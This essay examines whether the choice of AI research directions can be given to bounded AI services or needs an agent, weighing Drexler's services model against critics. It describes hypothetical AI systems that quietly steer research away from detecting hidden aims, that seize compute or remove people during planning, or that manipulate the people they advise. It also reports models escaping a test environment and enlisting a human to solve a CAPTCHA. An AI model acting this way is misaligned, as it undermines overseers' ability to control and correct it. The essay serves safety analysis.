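# Delegating the choice of research directions to AI tools

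## Research directions, bounded services and agents

AI systems now do much of the work of AI research and development, which consists of designing, training and testing AI systems. They write code, run experiments and report results, often for hours without supervision. A *research direction* is a question or line of work, beyond a single experiment, that a person or system commits time and compute to. Compute is processing time on specialised chips, which is costly and usually scarce. Humans still mostly choose the directions. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a risk assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on AI agents to set research agendas. It remains an open question whether people can delegate this choice to AI tools too, and if so, to what kind of tool.

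*When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a study in which people picked the problem and wrote the scoring rule, while Claude-based agents designed every experiment. The problem, an open one in AI safety, was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share recovered of the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered roughly 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

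### Five decisions in one project

To see what "picking the problem" involves and how it differs from later decisions, suppose a team of four at an AI company has three months and a fixed amount of compute.

A team of four has to choose which problem with their company's language model to work on. The model makes mistakes with long contracts, because by page 90 it no longer applies a definition from page 2. It also agrees too readily with users who are wrong, and it costs too much to train. The team chooses the contract problem. They didn't base this choice on a calculation, and they won't be able to measure later whether it was right, because nobody will see what they would have done with the other two problems.

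Now they need an approach. They could change the training data to include long documents with questions about the early pages, or they could change the model's internal design. In principle they could try both and compare the results, but either one would take most of the three months, so in practice the team has to guess, and it chooses to change the data.

The experiment is easier to check. The team trains two small models that differ only in their data and tests both on 500 questions about contracts. A colleague can point out that some test questions also appear in the training documents, or that one run of each model is too few to distinguish an improvement from luck. It is harder to judge whether a small model is a fair stand-in for the large one, because the team can find out only by doing the expensive run.

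The model trained with the new data scores 64%, against 61% for the one trained without it. If the two models' errors are independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in three, so the team repeats the test with more questions and fresh training runs. The gap holds, but statistics alone don't explain its cause. The first model may remember page 2 better, or it may have learnt what sort of question people ask about contracts. A further experiment could separate the two explanations, provided someone thinks to run it.

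Finally, the team must decide whether to continue or stop. The three-point gain is real but small. They could train a larger model, change the data again, or drop the contracts and work on the agreeable model after all. They can't check this decision when they make it, just as they couldn't check their choice of problem. If they stop, they will probably never learn what another month of work would have produced.

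Real projects are less orderly. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers, conducted for the research group Epoch AI. They described a loop in which a bug or an odd result sets off a small investigation with its own hypotheses and experiments. Six stressed how much depends on planning and forming hypotheses, though they said these take little dedicated time and most of their work is coding and debugging. One called the choice of topic "such high leverage", because a project on an unimportant topic stays unimportant however well the team carries it out. All eight expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on implementation. They were right about coding, but within two years agents had also moved into experimental design.

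### Research taste

The team relied on what researchers call *research taste*, the judgement they use when no rule settles what to pursue, how to test it or when to stop. Some of it is intuition, such as the feeling that an anomaly is worth a week's work or that an explanation is too neat. Some of it is explicit knowledge of the field, such as what others have tried, which methods suit which questions and which findings would be new. People learn most of it from mentors and from their own failed projects.

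Two parts of it are *problem selection*, which is deciding which questions are worth working on, and *experimental taste*, which is designing and interpreting experiments once the question is fixed. Picking the contracts was problem selection, and noticing that one run proves little was experimental taste. Deciding whether to continue or stop draws on both, since it depends on what the three points mean and what else the team could be doing.

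A model may be good at choosing research problems and poor at experimenting on them, or the reverse, so evidence of one ability is not necessarily evidence of the other. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) give a model a fixed problem and measure how efficiently it experiments its way to a good score. They note that their test does not measure the ability to pick problems worth solving, and they warn that if this ability improves more slowly than experimental taste, their forecasts of AI progress are upper bounds.

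Problem selection is hard to measure and hard to learn because the feedback is poor, partly because it is slow. A small experiment gives results in hours or days, but it may take months or years to find out whether a problem was a good choice. A researcher who finishes two projects a year has twenty outcomes to learn from after a decade.

It is also noisy, because a good problem can fail when the team writes bad code and a dull one can succeed by luck. Rejected alternatives leave no record. Kanke avoided this last difficulty by having a separate system attempt all 415 small experiments that a set of models had proposed, including those the models ranked last. This was feasible because each experiment had to fit into 45 minutes on a single graphics processor. No company can do the same with directions that take a year each.

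Enno Fischer's *Scientific Promise* (2026) traces the difficulty back to Paul Feyerabend, who observed that a guarantee that an idea will perform can come only from the research one wanted the guarantee for. Fischer thinks the dilemma is only apparent, since there can be good reasons to expect success before the work is done. In one of Fischer's examples, Copernicus had no finished system to set against Ptolemy's, but he judged that further repairs were unlikely to make the old system both simpler and more accurate, and that a new start might do better. Fischer distinguishes this forward-looking assessment from the verdict possible afterwards, when a project's full value is evident. A person or machine choosing research directions can use only the forward-looking kind, helped by the track record of earlier choices.

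Expert opinion is an imperfect substitute for the missing outcomes because experts disagree. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to compare pairs of AI safety proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They also filtered the judgements for strong confidence. They estimated human agreement on the 92 pairs in the finished test at 77%, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers' judgements therefore overlap, but considerable disagreement remained even under conditions chosen to reduce it.

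Evidence could not settle some of that disagreement, because it concerns what people want from research. Fixing the contracts would bring in customers, stopping the model from agreeing with everyone might make it safer, and a cheaper training method would speed up every later project. Fischer separates a project's value for knowledge from its other benefits, concedes that the line between them is blurred, and counts comparing the outputs of rival projects among the subject's major difficulties. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) accordingly has language models choose between two plausible directions and describes the profile of their choices, without rating anyone's taste as high or low. Even where no single choice is right, some are wrong by almost anyone's values, such as a problem that someone solved last year or one on which no conceivable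 result would count as progress.

### Services and agents

The idea of AI as a set of services comes from Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The report defines services as "tasks performed to serve a client". A *bounded service* is an AI system that does a specified task with limited time and resources, delivers a result and stops. Drexler's standard example is translation. A superb translator might need to know a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task still ends once it has translated the text it was given.

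TasteVal contains a more recent kind of bounded service. Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two AI systems so that programming skill would not confound their measurement of taste. One of them, the Coder, receives a description of a single experiment, writes the code, runs it and sends back a report. It has no part in choosing the next experiment.

Two kinds of bounded service are directly relevant to choosing research directions. A *ranking service* scores or orders the research proposals it is given. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built one by training a small language model on pairs of published ideas whose results were already known. The model takes a research goal and descriptions of two methods, and predicts which method will score better on a given benchmark before anyone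 has run an experiment. A *proposal service* writes candidate research projects on request. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), a population of language-model agents retrieves earlier papers from a collection and writes more than 90,000 research proposals. The agents don't carry out the research they propose.

An *agent*, by contrast, is a system that pursues a goal over time by choosing its own intermediate steps and revising them as results arrive. The Researcher, the other system in TasteVal, is an agent. It tries to get the highest score it can within 40 hours of processor time. It chooses an experiment, reads the Coder's report, and uses it to choose the next experiment. It can also cancel a run that looks hopeless.

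Some definitions of "agent" are looser than this. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent as any system that carries out a task through a sequence of actions whose order and number a language model decides during the task. By that definition the Coder is also an agent, since nobody scripts its steps. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) is closer to the sense needed here. It emphasizes the complexity of the goal and describes advanced agents as systems that break a large goal into smaller ones, plan over many steps and change strategy as circumstances change.

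Bounded services and agents still overlap. The Researcher stops when its budget runs out, and the Coder makes many small choices within its task. They differ in who holds the goal between tasks. The Coder leaves that to the Researcher, which holds the goal for a single run, where people have set both the problem and the stopping point. A head of research holds it for years, without a task description that defines when the job is done.

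Drexler's larger model is called *comprehensive AI services* (CAIS). In this model, general intelligence can come from many task-focused services combined, including services that develop new ones. Since AI research is itself a collection of tasks, services can automate it piece by piece, and the technology can improve quickly without any single system that rewrites itself. The services could also build agents, which would be useful for some purposes but not necessary for any of them.

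### Two claims in one

If Drexler is right, choosing research directions should eventually become one more task for bounded tools. The claim examined here is that it is the hardest part of AI research to delegate to them. Many people in the field have believed something similar. Owen, drawing on the 2024 interviews, placed research direction among the tasks that are harder to automate. Anthropic says that humans have an advantage "for now" in research taste, which includes choosing which problems matter.

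But "hard to delegate" can mean two things. One is that models currently pick worse problems than a good researcher would, which may not be true of the next model. Anthropic raises the possibility that taste is just another skill that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny.

It can also mean that any system that directs research well is no longer a bounded tool. On this view, good direction requires a system to pursue an aim over long periods, work out what each result implies for that aim, and reassign people and compute accordingly. A system that does all this is an agent, whatever its makers call it. Better models would make this claim more urgent without refuting it.

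The two claims need different evidence. If a model ranks proposals worse than experts do in a test, that supports the claim about ability but is not evidence for or against the claim about agency. A plain ranking service that reliably picked good directions would count against both claims.

The claim that choosing research directions well requires an agent matters more for safety than the claim that models choose badly. If models merely choose badly, a company that delegates the choice wastes compute, eventually notices that its research has stagnated, and takes the choice back. But if choosing well requires an agent, a company that delegates to get better research puts an agent in charge of how AI develops, and that agent could steer development towards its own ends.

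Such a system could steer research through ordinary decisions. Suppose it picks the invented company's projects every quarter, and one candidate is always a method for detecting hidden aims in AI models. Each quarter the system rejects the method for a respectable reason, such as that it is immature or that the contracts are more pressing. Any one of these decisions could reflect good judgement. Because problem selection has so few checkable answers, a reviewer who looked at the decisions one by one would find it very hard to tell whether the system was biased.

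The effects could also build up. Anthropic describes a possible future in which AI systems design their own successors. In that scenario, the occasional misalignment of today's models, meaning behaviour that conflicts with their makers' intentions, becomes more frequent and less understood with each generation until people lose control of the systems. A system that chose the research directions would influence each generation, including whether anyone studied the misalignment.

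## The case that choosing directions can be a bounded service

Drexler's 2019 report covers the automation of AI research as a whole and has no chapter on choosing research directions. Anyone applying its services view to that choice has to work from the general argument and some scattered remarks on proposals, reviewers and budgets.

The general argument is that services can automate AI research one task at a time, and that each automated task speeds up work on the rest. People still choose research directions themselves, but the argument makes no exception for that task.

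In the automated searches of the late 2010s, people listed the building blocks that a neural network could use, and software tried out the combinations. Drexler thought that drawing up such lists, along with "the definition and construction of tasks", would depend on human insight "for some time to come". Deciding what a search should cover is much like choosing a research direction, so on this view choosing directions would be one of the last things people hand over to AI.

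None of this shows that they will hand it to a bounded system. To argue for that, Drexler describes research as a set of loosely coupled tasks, such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips, none of which requires a system that can do everything. The tasks have to be coordinated, but he treats coordination as another service that some providers perform for others. The case for bounded direction-setting depends on treating coordination this way, and critics think this is where an agent would enter the system.

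### Improvement without a self-improving system

In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design better machines, which design better ones, and so on. Later writers mostly pictured a single agent that rewrites itself. Drexler argues that separate services could produce the same acceleration. Suppose one service finds a better training method, and another uses it to train a better programming model. Developers test the new model and replace the old one with it, and the first service can then use the new model in its search for training methods. Research speeds up with every round, but no system changes itself, and each release is fixed software that people can examine before they use it. Drexler compares this with the existing community of AI researchers, whose loosely connected groups together improve every part of the technology.

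Drexler calls nearly complete automation of AI research "a natural consequence" of taking advanced AI seriously. He expects people to move from technical work to describing tasks and judging results, but he denies that full automation requires one system to do it all. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander read this view as less radical in *Book Review: Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He took it to mean that human researchers would go on putting the pieces together, and that automating every part of AI research would be an odd project and nobody's first choice.

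Drexler thinks a company with such services would gain very little from an agent. Building an agent that improves itself first requires technology that can build capable AI systems, and the company could use that technology directly to make whatever services it wants. The agent would need the same machinery for designing, testing and correcting. Putting that machinery inside one opaque system hides it from inspection without making it any simpler.

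Alexander objected that a system that only gives people plans would achieve less than an agent that carries them out, so there would eventually be pressure to build the agent. Drexler replies that, for strategy, a system able to make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. He accepts that machines may take control when someone has to act within seconds, as when a missile is coming or a market is moving, but strategic choices usually leave time to read a list of options. Even in a hurry, a person could pick from a list of good options by instinct and lose little. A company that chooses its research projects once a quarter has enough time to choose this way, at least while a quarter is still a short time in AI research.

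### What people do while the research runs

Drexler tries to avoid the apparent choice between slowing fast research down and losing control of it by separating three kinds of human involvement. *Participation* means doing some of the work inside the research loop, which can cause delays. *Guidance* means setting objectives and assessing results. *Monitoring* means watching where information and resources go, and what the finished components can do, so that people can step in. Guidance and monitoring take place outside the loop, so the next experiment needn't wait for them.

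Suppose an AI system runs experiments on a training method that take an hour each. If a manager must approve each one and takes eight hours to reply, the system completes one experiment every nine hours. It can run all week if the manager instead writes down in advance what counts as an improvement and reviews the results on Friday. In Drexler's version, people's feedback can also help "R&D-management components" allocate resources. He therefore lets machines make some choices of project, moving resources between lines of basic research towards objectives that people have set.

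He is relaxed about this because algorithms and training methods have no direct effect on the world until someone builds an application with them. But that doesn't address the danger, described earlier, that a system keeps finding respectable reasons to reject work on detecting hidden aims. That harm comes from research nobody did, so it can happen without any application misbehaving. Monitoring could still catch it if the monitors check which projects got compute over several years, as well as what the finished components can do.

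### Dividing the choice into services

Drexler comes closest to this subject when he discusses medical research. Under the heading "research direction" he lists resource allocation, project management, competitors and reviewers. He says that allocating resources requires someone to assess competing proposals for technical merit and for their costs and benefits to people. Elsewhere he describes engineering services that generate, simulate and score candidate designs. He never combines these parts into a system for choosing research directions, so the sequence below is a reconstruction, including its stopping points and its separation of prediction from ranking.

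| Step | Receives | Returns | Stops when | Nearest equivalent in Drexler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Experiment results, recent papers, a reading budget | A summary of findings, anomalies and open questions, with the evidence for each | It delivers the summary or the budget runs out | Services that assess how earlier products performed |
| Proposal | The summary, the company's aims, a limit on project size | 30 project descriptions, each with a cost | It delivers the thirtieth | Competing "proposers" |
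| Prediction | One project description and the summary | Probabilities for a list of possible outcomes | It delivers the forecast for that project | Models that take a situation and an action and predict the result |
| Ranking | All the forecasts, and criteria that people wrote | An ordered list with reasons | It delivers the list | Scoring of candidate designs |
| Commitment | The list and the budget | An allocation of staff and compute | It has allocated the budget | People who keep strategic choices, or components that allocate resources |

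The team with the contract problem could use such a system at the start of its three months. The survey service reports the language model's three problems, and the 30 proposals include a project for each. The prediction service gives the contract project a 60% chance of success, the agreeableness project 30%, and the project on cheaper training 20%.

Those forecasts don't settle the order, because the company also has to say what success would be worth. Suppose its criteria give the three projects 5, 8 and 12 points. Multiplying the points by the chances of success gives 3.0 for the contracts and 2.4 for each of the others, so the contracts come first. If the managers then decide that safety matters more and raise the project on agreeableness from 8 to 11 points, it scores 3.3 and takes the lead, even though the forecasts haven't changed. The reason to separate prediction from ranking is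 that people can then disagree with the machine's forecasts without giving up control over what they want, and a manager who dislikes the result can see whether to question the forecasts or the points.

The managers can read the list and choose, or they can adopt a rule, such as funding projects from the top down until the compute runs out. In Drexler's terms, managers who choose from the list are participating, while those who write the criteria and the rule are giving guidance. With the rule in place, the system can start new projects without waiting for the managers.

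The process restarts on schedule after three months. The contract project is again one candidate among others, and the survey now includes its three-point gain. No service retains any memory of having recommended the project, so none has an earlier choice to defend. The disadvantage is that the original rationale is also lost unless someone wrote it down, and a direction that needs two years to produce results must be chosen eight times.

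Parts of this already exist in some form. The model that Mule and colleagues trained makes a narrow kind of prediction, and the agents in *IdeaTaste* write proposals in bulk. How well such services work is a separate question. The reconstruction shows that each step can have a definite input, output and end, and that people can keep the goal from one quarter to the next in criteria they wrote and can rewrite.

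### What is supposed to keep it safe

Drexler's first argument is that the tasks are limited. People who worry about powerful agents point out that almost any long-term goal gives a system reasons to stay in operation, gather resources and resist changes to its aims, since these help it succeed later. A ranking service whose task ends with today's list has no use for more compute tomorrow. Drexler adds that if developers also penalize a service for the computation it uses, training will tend to remove whatever doesn't help with the task, including any planning to seize power.

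He also wants several services to do each job. Collusion is hardest among many different systems that each act once, know different things and can't observe most of the others' actions, so he recommends rival proposers, a varied set of critics, and fixed copies that keep no memory from one problem to the next. In the neglected safety research example, one biased proposal service couldn't keep the subject off the list, because a rival might propose it. The bias would have to extend to all the proposers, or to the services that predict and rank, and a single honest critic could point it out.

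Drexler warns against training an adviser to bring about good results, because the adviser can then earn more credit by getting the client to accept its advice. He would instead train it to give advice that leads to good results *if* the client accepts it.

Suppose a project is worth *V* if the team does it and nothing if the team rejects it, and let *p* be the chance that the team accepts it. An adviser that gets credit for results will try to maximise *p* × *V*. If a dull but important project has *V* = 10 and *p* = 0.5, and a fashionable one has *V* = 6 and *p* = 0.9, the dull project scores 5 and the fashionable one 5.4, so the adviser recommends the fashionable one. It could also raise *p* by exaggerating the merits of either project. An adviser scored on *V* alone recommends the dull project and gains nothing by persuading anyone.

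This is harder to apply in research than it looks, because nobody observes *V* for a project that the team rejects. If the company grades its prediction service only on the projects it funds, an absurdly pessimistic forecast won't lower the service's grade as long as it stops the project. One remedy, which goes beyond what Drexler proposes, is to fund a few projects at random whatever their rank, so that any forecast might be tested. This takes little compute for small experiments, but for projects that take months, the company would have to spend a lot of compute on ideas it thinks are poor and would still have only a handful of results after several years.

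The company can also reintroduce the problem by accident. Suppose it replaces its proposal service every year and keeps whichever version the managers like best. This selects for versions that please the managers, even if none was trained to do so. Drexler sees this danger in markets for advice, where he expects competition to favour appealing messages over true ones. He also says that services working together could develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He claims that people can build such a system safely but doesn't promise that they will.

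### One model in every role

In 2019 Drexler expected the services to be separate, specialised systems. He saw no compelling advantage in training one system to converse, drive and do AI research, and found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across the whole range of human knowledge. A month after his report, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. Developers now usually train a *foundation model* once on a very broad range of material, then adapt it to many tasks.

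Some readers came to think that general models, which can be adapted to many tasks, undermined the services picture. They do at least change the economics greatly. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to train a specialised system for any one task. Five services for choosing research directions would then cost $5 trillion, and companies would automate tasks slowly, starting with the most profitable. Now suppose a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion. The same five services would cost $1.004 trillion, and almost any other task could then be added for $1 billion. The figures are invented, but they show why automation could come quickly after a long wait. They also suggest that a few companies will supply the models behind most services, because few can afford to train a general model.

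Drexler revisited his report in 2023. He thought its abstract model had held up well, although he had not foreseen anything like the current technology, in which one model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He concluded that general ability makes specialised roles easier to fill, since developers can fit a general model to a role with some extra training or just instructions. But he conceded that the breadth of language models' abilities weakened his argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. Such agents now seemed easier to build than he had supposed, and he thought people would probably build them. He still saw no good argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable, or safer, than an organisation of models with distinct roles.

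Language models also bear on two doubts that Alexander had raised. People handle problems with few precedents by using common sense drawn from thousands of unrelated subjects. Alexander wondered whether a service could have that common sense, and whether developers might have to create it by letting systems train themselves in simulated worlds, which could produce agents. Models have since acquired a great deal of general knowledge by learning to predict text. This helps the services view, because choosing a research direction may require some knowledge of customers, hardware, safety and the habits of rival laboratories. But developers now also train their models to carry out long tasks by acting, which is less favorable to that view.

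A bounded role, such as ranking, is defined by what the service receives, what it returns and when it stops. All of these can stay the same whichever model does the work. Drexler had already distinguished what a system knows from the task it performs in 2019, using the example of a translator that knows chemistry but only translates.

Specialisation provided a safeguard that general models lack, because it limited what each system could do. Drexler compared specialised systems to vehicles, noting that a racing car can't carry a busload of passengers and a bus will never set a speed record. A general model that ranks proposals can also plan, program and write persuasively. Its limits now come mostly from the operator, who decides which documents it sees, which tools it can use, whether it keeps a memory and when it stops. These limits can be real, but the operator has to maintain them and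 can remove them far more easily than anyone could rebuild a specialised system to do a different job.

Competition between services suffers more. If the proposers, predictors and critics are all copies of one model, they share its blind spots. Drexler lists similarity among the conditions that make collusion easier, but copies can share a bias without colluding. Suppose the underlying model slightly undervalues research on hidden aims. The proposal service then suggests little of it, the prediction service predicts that it will probably fail, and the critics don't flag the problem, even though the copies never communicated. Erasing their memories would help against collusion but wouldn't remove the shared bias.

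A company can reduce the problem by using models from different developers, although there may be only a few and they may have been trained on much the same material. It can also add proposals written by experts and check whether the models keep ranking good ones on a particular topic near the bottom. That check requires researchers who can still recognise a good proposal without a model's help.

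## The case that a service asked to improve AI is a general agent

Drexler's safeguards depend on each service having a task that ends. His critics doubt that anyone can divide AI research into such tasks without making the research worse. The dispute began before his report, as an argument about "tools".

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of powerful AI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his main example, Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one. Karnofsky described both tools and agents as programs that first calculate which action *A* would maximise some quantity *P*, given the data *D*. A tool then displays *A* with its likely effects, while an agent carries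 *A* out. As long as programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can choose to have the program display *A* instead of carrying it out. In AI research, *A* might be a project and *P* the expected progress per hour of compute, in which case a ranking service would show the project to a manager and an agent would start it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied the same year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed tool AIs in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and the essayist Gwern attacked the idea at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Richard Ngo answered Drexler in *Comments on CAIS* (2019). Ngo argues that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He agrees that services will probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs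 well before anyone builds a single system that outperforms humans at nearly everything, but he trusts Drexler's model less for the period after that.

None of these critics wrote specifically about choosing research directions, so applying their arguments to that choice takes some reconstruction. It also requires separating the two parts of the phrase "general agent". A system is general if it can do most things, and it is an agent if it pursues a goal over time. A program that plays chess to win isn't general, and an encyclopaedia that could answer any question wouldn't be an agent. Some of the critics' arguments are about what a system can do, and others are about what goals it pursues.

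### A task without a natural end

Suppose the company with the contract problem tells an AI service to "improve our language model". The instruction doesn't specify whether accuracy, safety or cost matters most, which experiments to run, or when the job is finished. The service must decide these things itself, and revise its decisions when a result shows that the test was faulty or that the real problem lies elsewhere. If choosing and revising its own subgoals makes a system an agent, then any service that can follow this instruction is one.

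Ngo comes closest to making this argument. His example of a task that is hard to divide among services is writing his own essay. As he wrote, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations, reading and background knowledge and kept changing. He couldn't see how several services would share the understanding of an idea, or how one service that understood it would pass that understanding to another that wrote essays. Someone who has worked on the contracts for three months has a similar impression of the project. A survey service would have to compress that impression into a summary without knowing which detail the next decision will depend on.

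Ngo then asks what would combine the separate services if they existed. An "overseer" that could assemble them for any new task would need a broad understanding of the world. It would probably also have to work over very long periods to carry out and monitor complex plans. He accepts that developers can make many services short-sighted, but doubts that they can do so with the overseer. Bostrom gives a related reason to want general software. By the time people had written a special program for every task in the economy, some tasks would have changed and new ones would have appeared, so software that could discover tasks for itself would have a great advantage. Choosing research problems can fairly be described as discovering tasks.

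Drexler can answer that nobody needs to give the open-ended instruction to improve AI, because people can ask for particular improvements. He argues that optimising a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task. Thousands of people already work on improving AI, and nearly all of them are working on a specific improvement at any given time.

A vague instruction can still describe a job that ends. A firm can ask a consultant to improve its business, and the consultant can choose the topics, deliver a report on Friday and stop. A service could likewise spend two hours and a fixed amount of compute on 30 proposals for improving a model. It would choose many subgoals in those two hours and have none afterwards. The vague instruction therefore requires the service to use judgement while it works, but doesn't require the years of work towards a goal that make Ngo's overseer worrying.

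But someone still has to choose the research direction by deciding which improvements to order. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too, and thought their real disagreement would then be about how well a divided overseer competes with an undivided one. He noted that even on the simple tasks of 2019, systems trained as a whole were beating systems whose parts people had designed. Drexler points out that systems trained on seemingly indivisible tasks learn to divide the labour internally. But if any useful internal part counts as a service, then so does each lobe of the human brain. Learned internal division also doesn't address Ngo's doubt that divisions people can specify or understand will be competitive.

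The remaining argument is that dividing the choice of directions makes the choice worse, perhaps by enough that companies will stop dividing it. Experiments can test this claim about performance, but they can't show whether "improve AI" is a proper task.

### Searching over plans

A system that recommends research plans has to generate candidates and predict where each would lead. A better search finds more plans that people would have missed. Some of these will work in unwelcome ways, such as by securing extra compute, fewer interruptions or obedient managers, which would help almost any research programme. A search that selects only for effectiveness won't exclude these plans. On this argument, a system that finds excellent research plans already contains the dangerous part of an agent, even if it only outputs text.

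Karnofsky had sketched a program that goes through all possible actions and reports the best. Yudkowsky's reply was mainly about how much such a search involves. Nobody can list all possible research plans. Even for the Rubik's cube, where anyone can check a solution, it took about 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that could solve every position in at most 20. A tool that planned better than people would need to be able to do original research and write its own software. Yudkowsky concluded that tools and agents would be much more alike in their internal workings than in their outward behavior, and that designing either safely would take the same expertise. He didn't conclude that planning tools are impossible, or that all of them turn into agents.

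Bostrom describes how a search could lead to action. Advanced software may plan its own search, deciding which areas to explore first, what data to gather and how to use its computers. If it looks for ways to make success more likely before the deadline, it may find a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating people who might interrupt it. A manager can reject a dangerous research plan in the output, but nobody reviews the plan for the search itself, because the software carries it out before it gives an answer. Karnofsky proposes displaying the answer instead of executing it, but that comes too late to stop the software from acting during the search.

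For Bostrom's scenario to occur, the software must have a criterion that rewards success by any means, and it must be able to acquire the computers. Drexler disputes that intelligence brings such a criterion with it, citing Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If so, a very intelligent system can have a limited goal, such as producing the best list it can by five o'clock on the machines provided.

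A machine can be highly rational without maximising anything about the world at large. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions, that person acts as if maximising expected utility, Σ *pᵢu*(*xᵢ*), where *pᵢ* is the probability of outcome *xᵢ* and *u*(*xᵢ*) is a number for how good it is. But the theorem doesn't restrict what *u* depends on. If *u* depends only on the accuracy of today's forecasts, the machine is indifferent between all futures in which those forecasts are equally accurate. Drexler adds that a system that acts only once can't choose inconsistently, so it meets the conditions trivially.

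This reply is weaker for systems that learn. A person wrote down *P* in Karnofsky's program, but nobody writes down what a neural network searches for internally. Training keeps whatever scores well, so the network may end up searching for something that merely accompanied *P* in the training data. Programmers also can't point to the line where the network stops calculating and starts executing. Bostrom thought that if tools need very powerful internal search, it would be better to design an agent from the start, because the criteria that determine its output would be easier to see. That advice helps little with today's networks, because their criteria are hard to see whether they are built as tools or as agents.

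The system's access matters more. A service that reads documents, runs on a fixed amount of compute and returns text can plan to get more computers, but the plan has no effect unless the service finds a security flaw or persuades a reader. Bostrom's example is less far-fetched for a service that runs experiments while it plans, because that service needs permission to start jobs on the company's machines.

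*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, mentions two incidents. OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and another OpenAI model thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep machines out. Both models had a goal and some means of acting on it. The incidents are good evidence that such systems find ways to pursue a goal that their testers didn't plan for, but they don't show that a service that only ranks proposals will begin to act.

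People can also act on the tool's behalf. *Tools want to become agents* considers a tool that looks for the best plan using its owner's resources, such as money, energy and social influence. The AI is one of those resources, perhaps the most effective, so the best plan may be to use it as an agent. A tool advising a company on two years of research could honestly recommend that the company put it in charge instead of consulting it every quarter. That recommendation doesn't make the tool an agent unless someone accepts it. Managers can also ask for the best plan in which people keep the decision, though they would then know they were giving up a plan the tool rated higher.

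Plans whose faults nobody can see are harder to guard against. Yudkowsky's example is a chess computer, whose full reason for a move is a tree of billions of continuations. If the owners demand plans they can understand, the system has to model what its readers will believe, and what they believe can affect the outcome. Suppose the prediction service says that the project on agreeableness will fail, so the team gives the project to its least experienced member, and it fails for that reason.

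In *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, an online discussion from 2012, one participant said that a tool would tend to optimise its answer separately from the way it presents the answer. If developers can enforce that separation, the service gains nothing by choosing a forecast for its effect on the team. The separation doesn't help managers who can't judge the answer, however clearly the tool presents it. Gwern adds that people check less as they come to trust a tool.

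The argument from search therefore shows that a stronger planner needs tighter limits on what it can access and more competent readers of its plans, but not that a planner must act on those plans. A ranking service without tools needs these precautions least, and a service that plans by running experiments needs them more.

### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern's main argument would apply even if agents posed no special danger. A system that chooses its own data and experiments learns more with the same resources than one that must use whatever it is given. Companies want the best results for their money, so they will replace tools with agents, including in research. In *Book Review*, Alexander raised this as an open question about Drexler's model. People constantly decide where to look, which book to read or whose advice to seek, and he wondered whether AI systems that do the same will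 eventually outperform those that don't.

Choosing each test after seeing the last result can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a language model always retains a definition in contracts up to a certain length, somewhere between 1 and 1,000 pages, and always loses it in longer ones. A team that fixes all its tests in advance needs about 1,000 of them to find the exact limit. A team that chooses each test after seeing the last can start at 500 pages, continue at 250 or 750, and finish after 10 tests, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. More generally, the number of examples needed to reduce the error to ε grows like 1/ε for the first method and like log(1/ε) for the second. Gwern takes this result from a survey by Burr Settles, and also notes that a trial can often stop after a fraction of the planned sample if its organisers check results as they come in.

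Gwern finds similar gains at every level of an AI system. Networks do better when they can concentrate on parts of their input or spend longer on hard cases, and training goes better when software picks the examples. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that human records didn't contain. Gwern's example of a robot arm is the closest parallel to research. A system that studied a record of random arm movements would find almost no successful grips to imitate, but it can eventually learn to grip if it tries its best movement, sees what happens and adjusts. Random experiments on a language model would be similarly uninformative.

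Gwern also offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it can do whatever a tool does. This holds for the best possible agent, but not necessarily for one that a company can afford to train. Gwern concedes that the agent needs enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help, and that agents can be harder to build and can need much more compute.

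A larger problem is what "agent" means here. The halving procedure chooses each experiment based on the previous one, but it is a few lines of code with no plans beyond the tenth test. Most of Gwern's examples resemble it. They show that adaptive systems beat fixed ones, which is important, but a system can adapt without having a goal that persists after the calculation ends.

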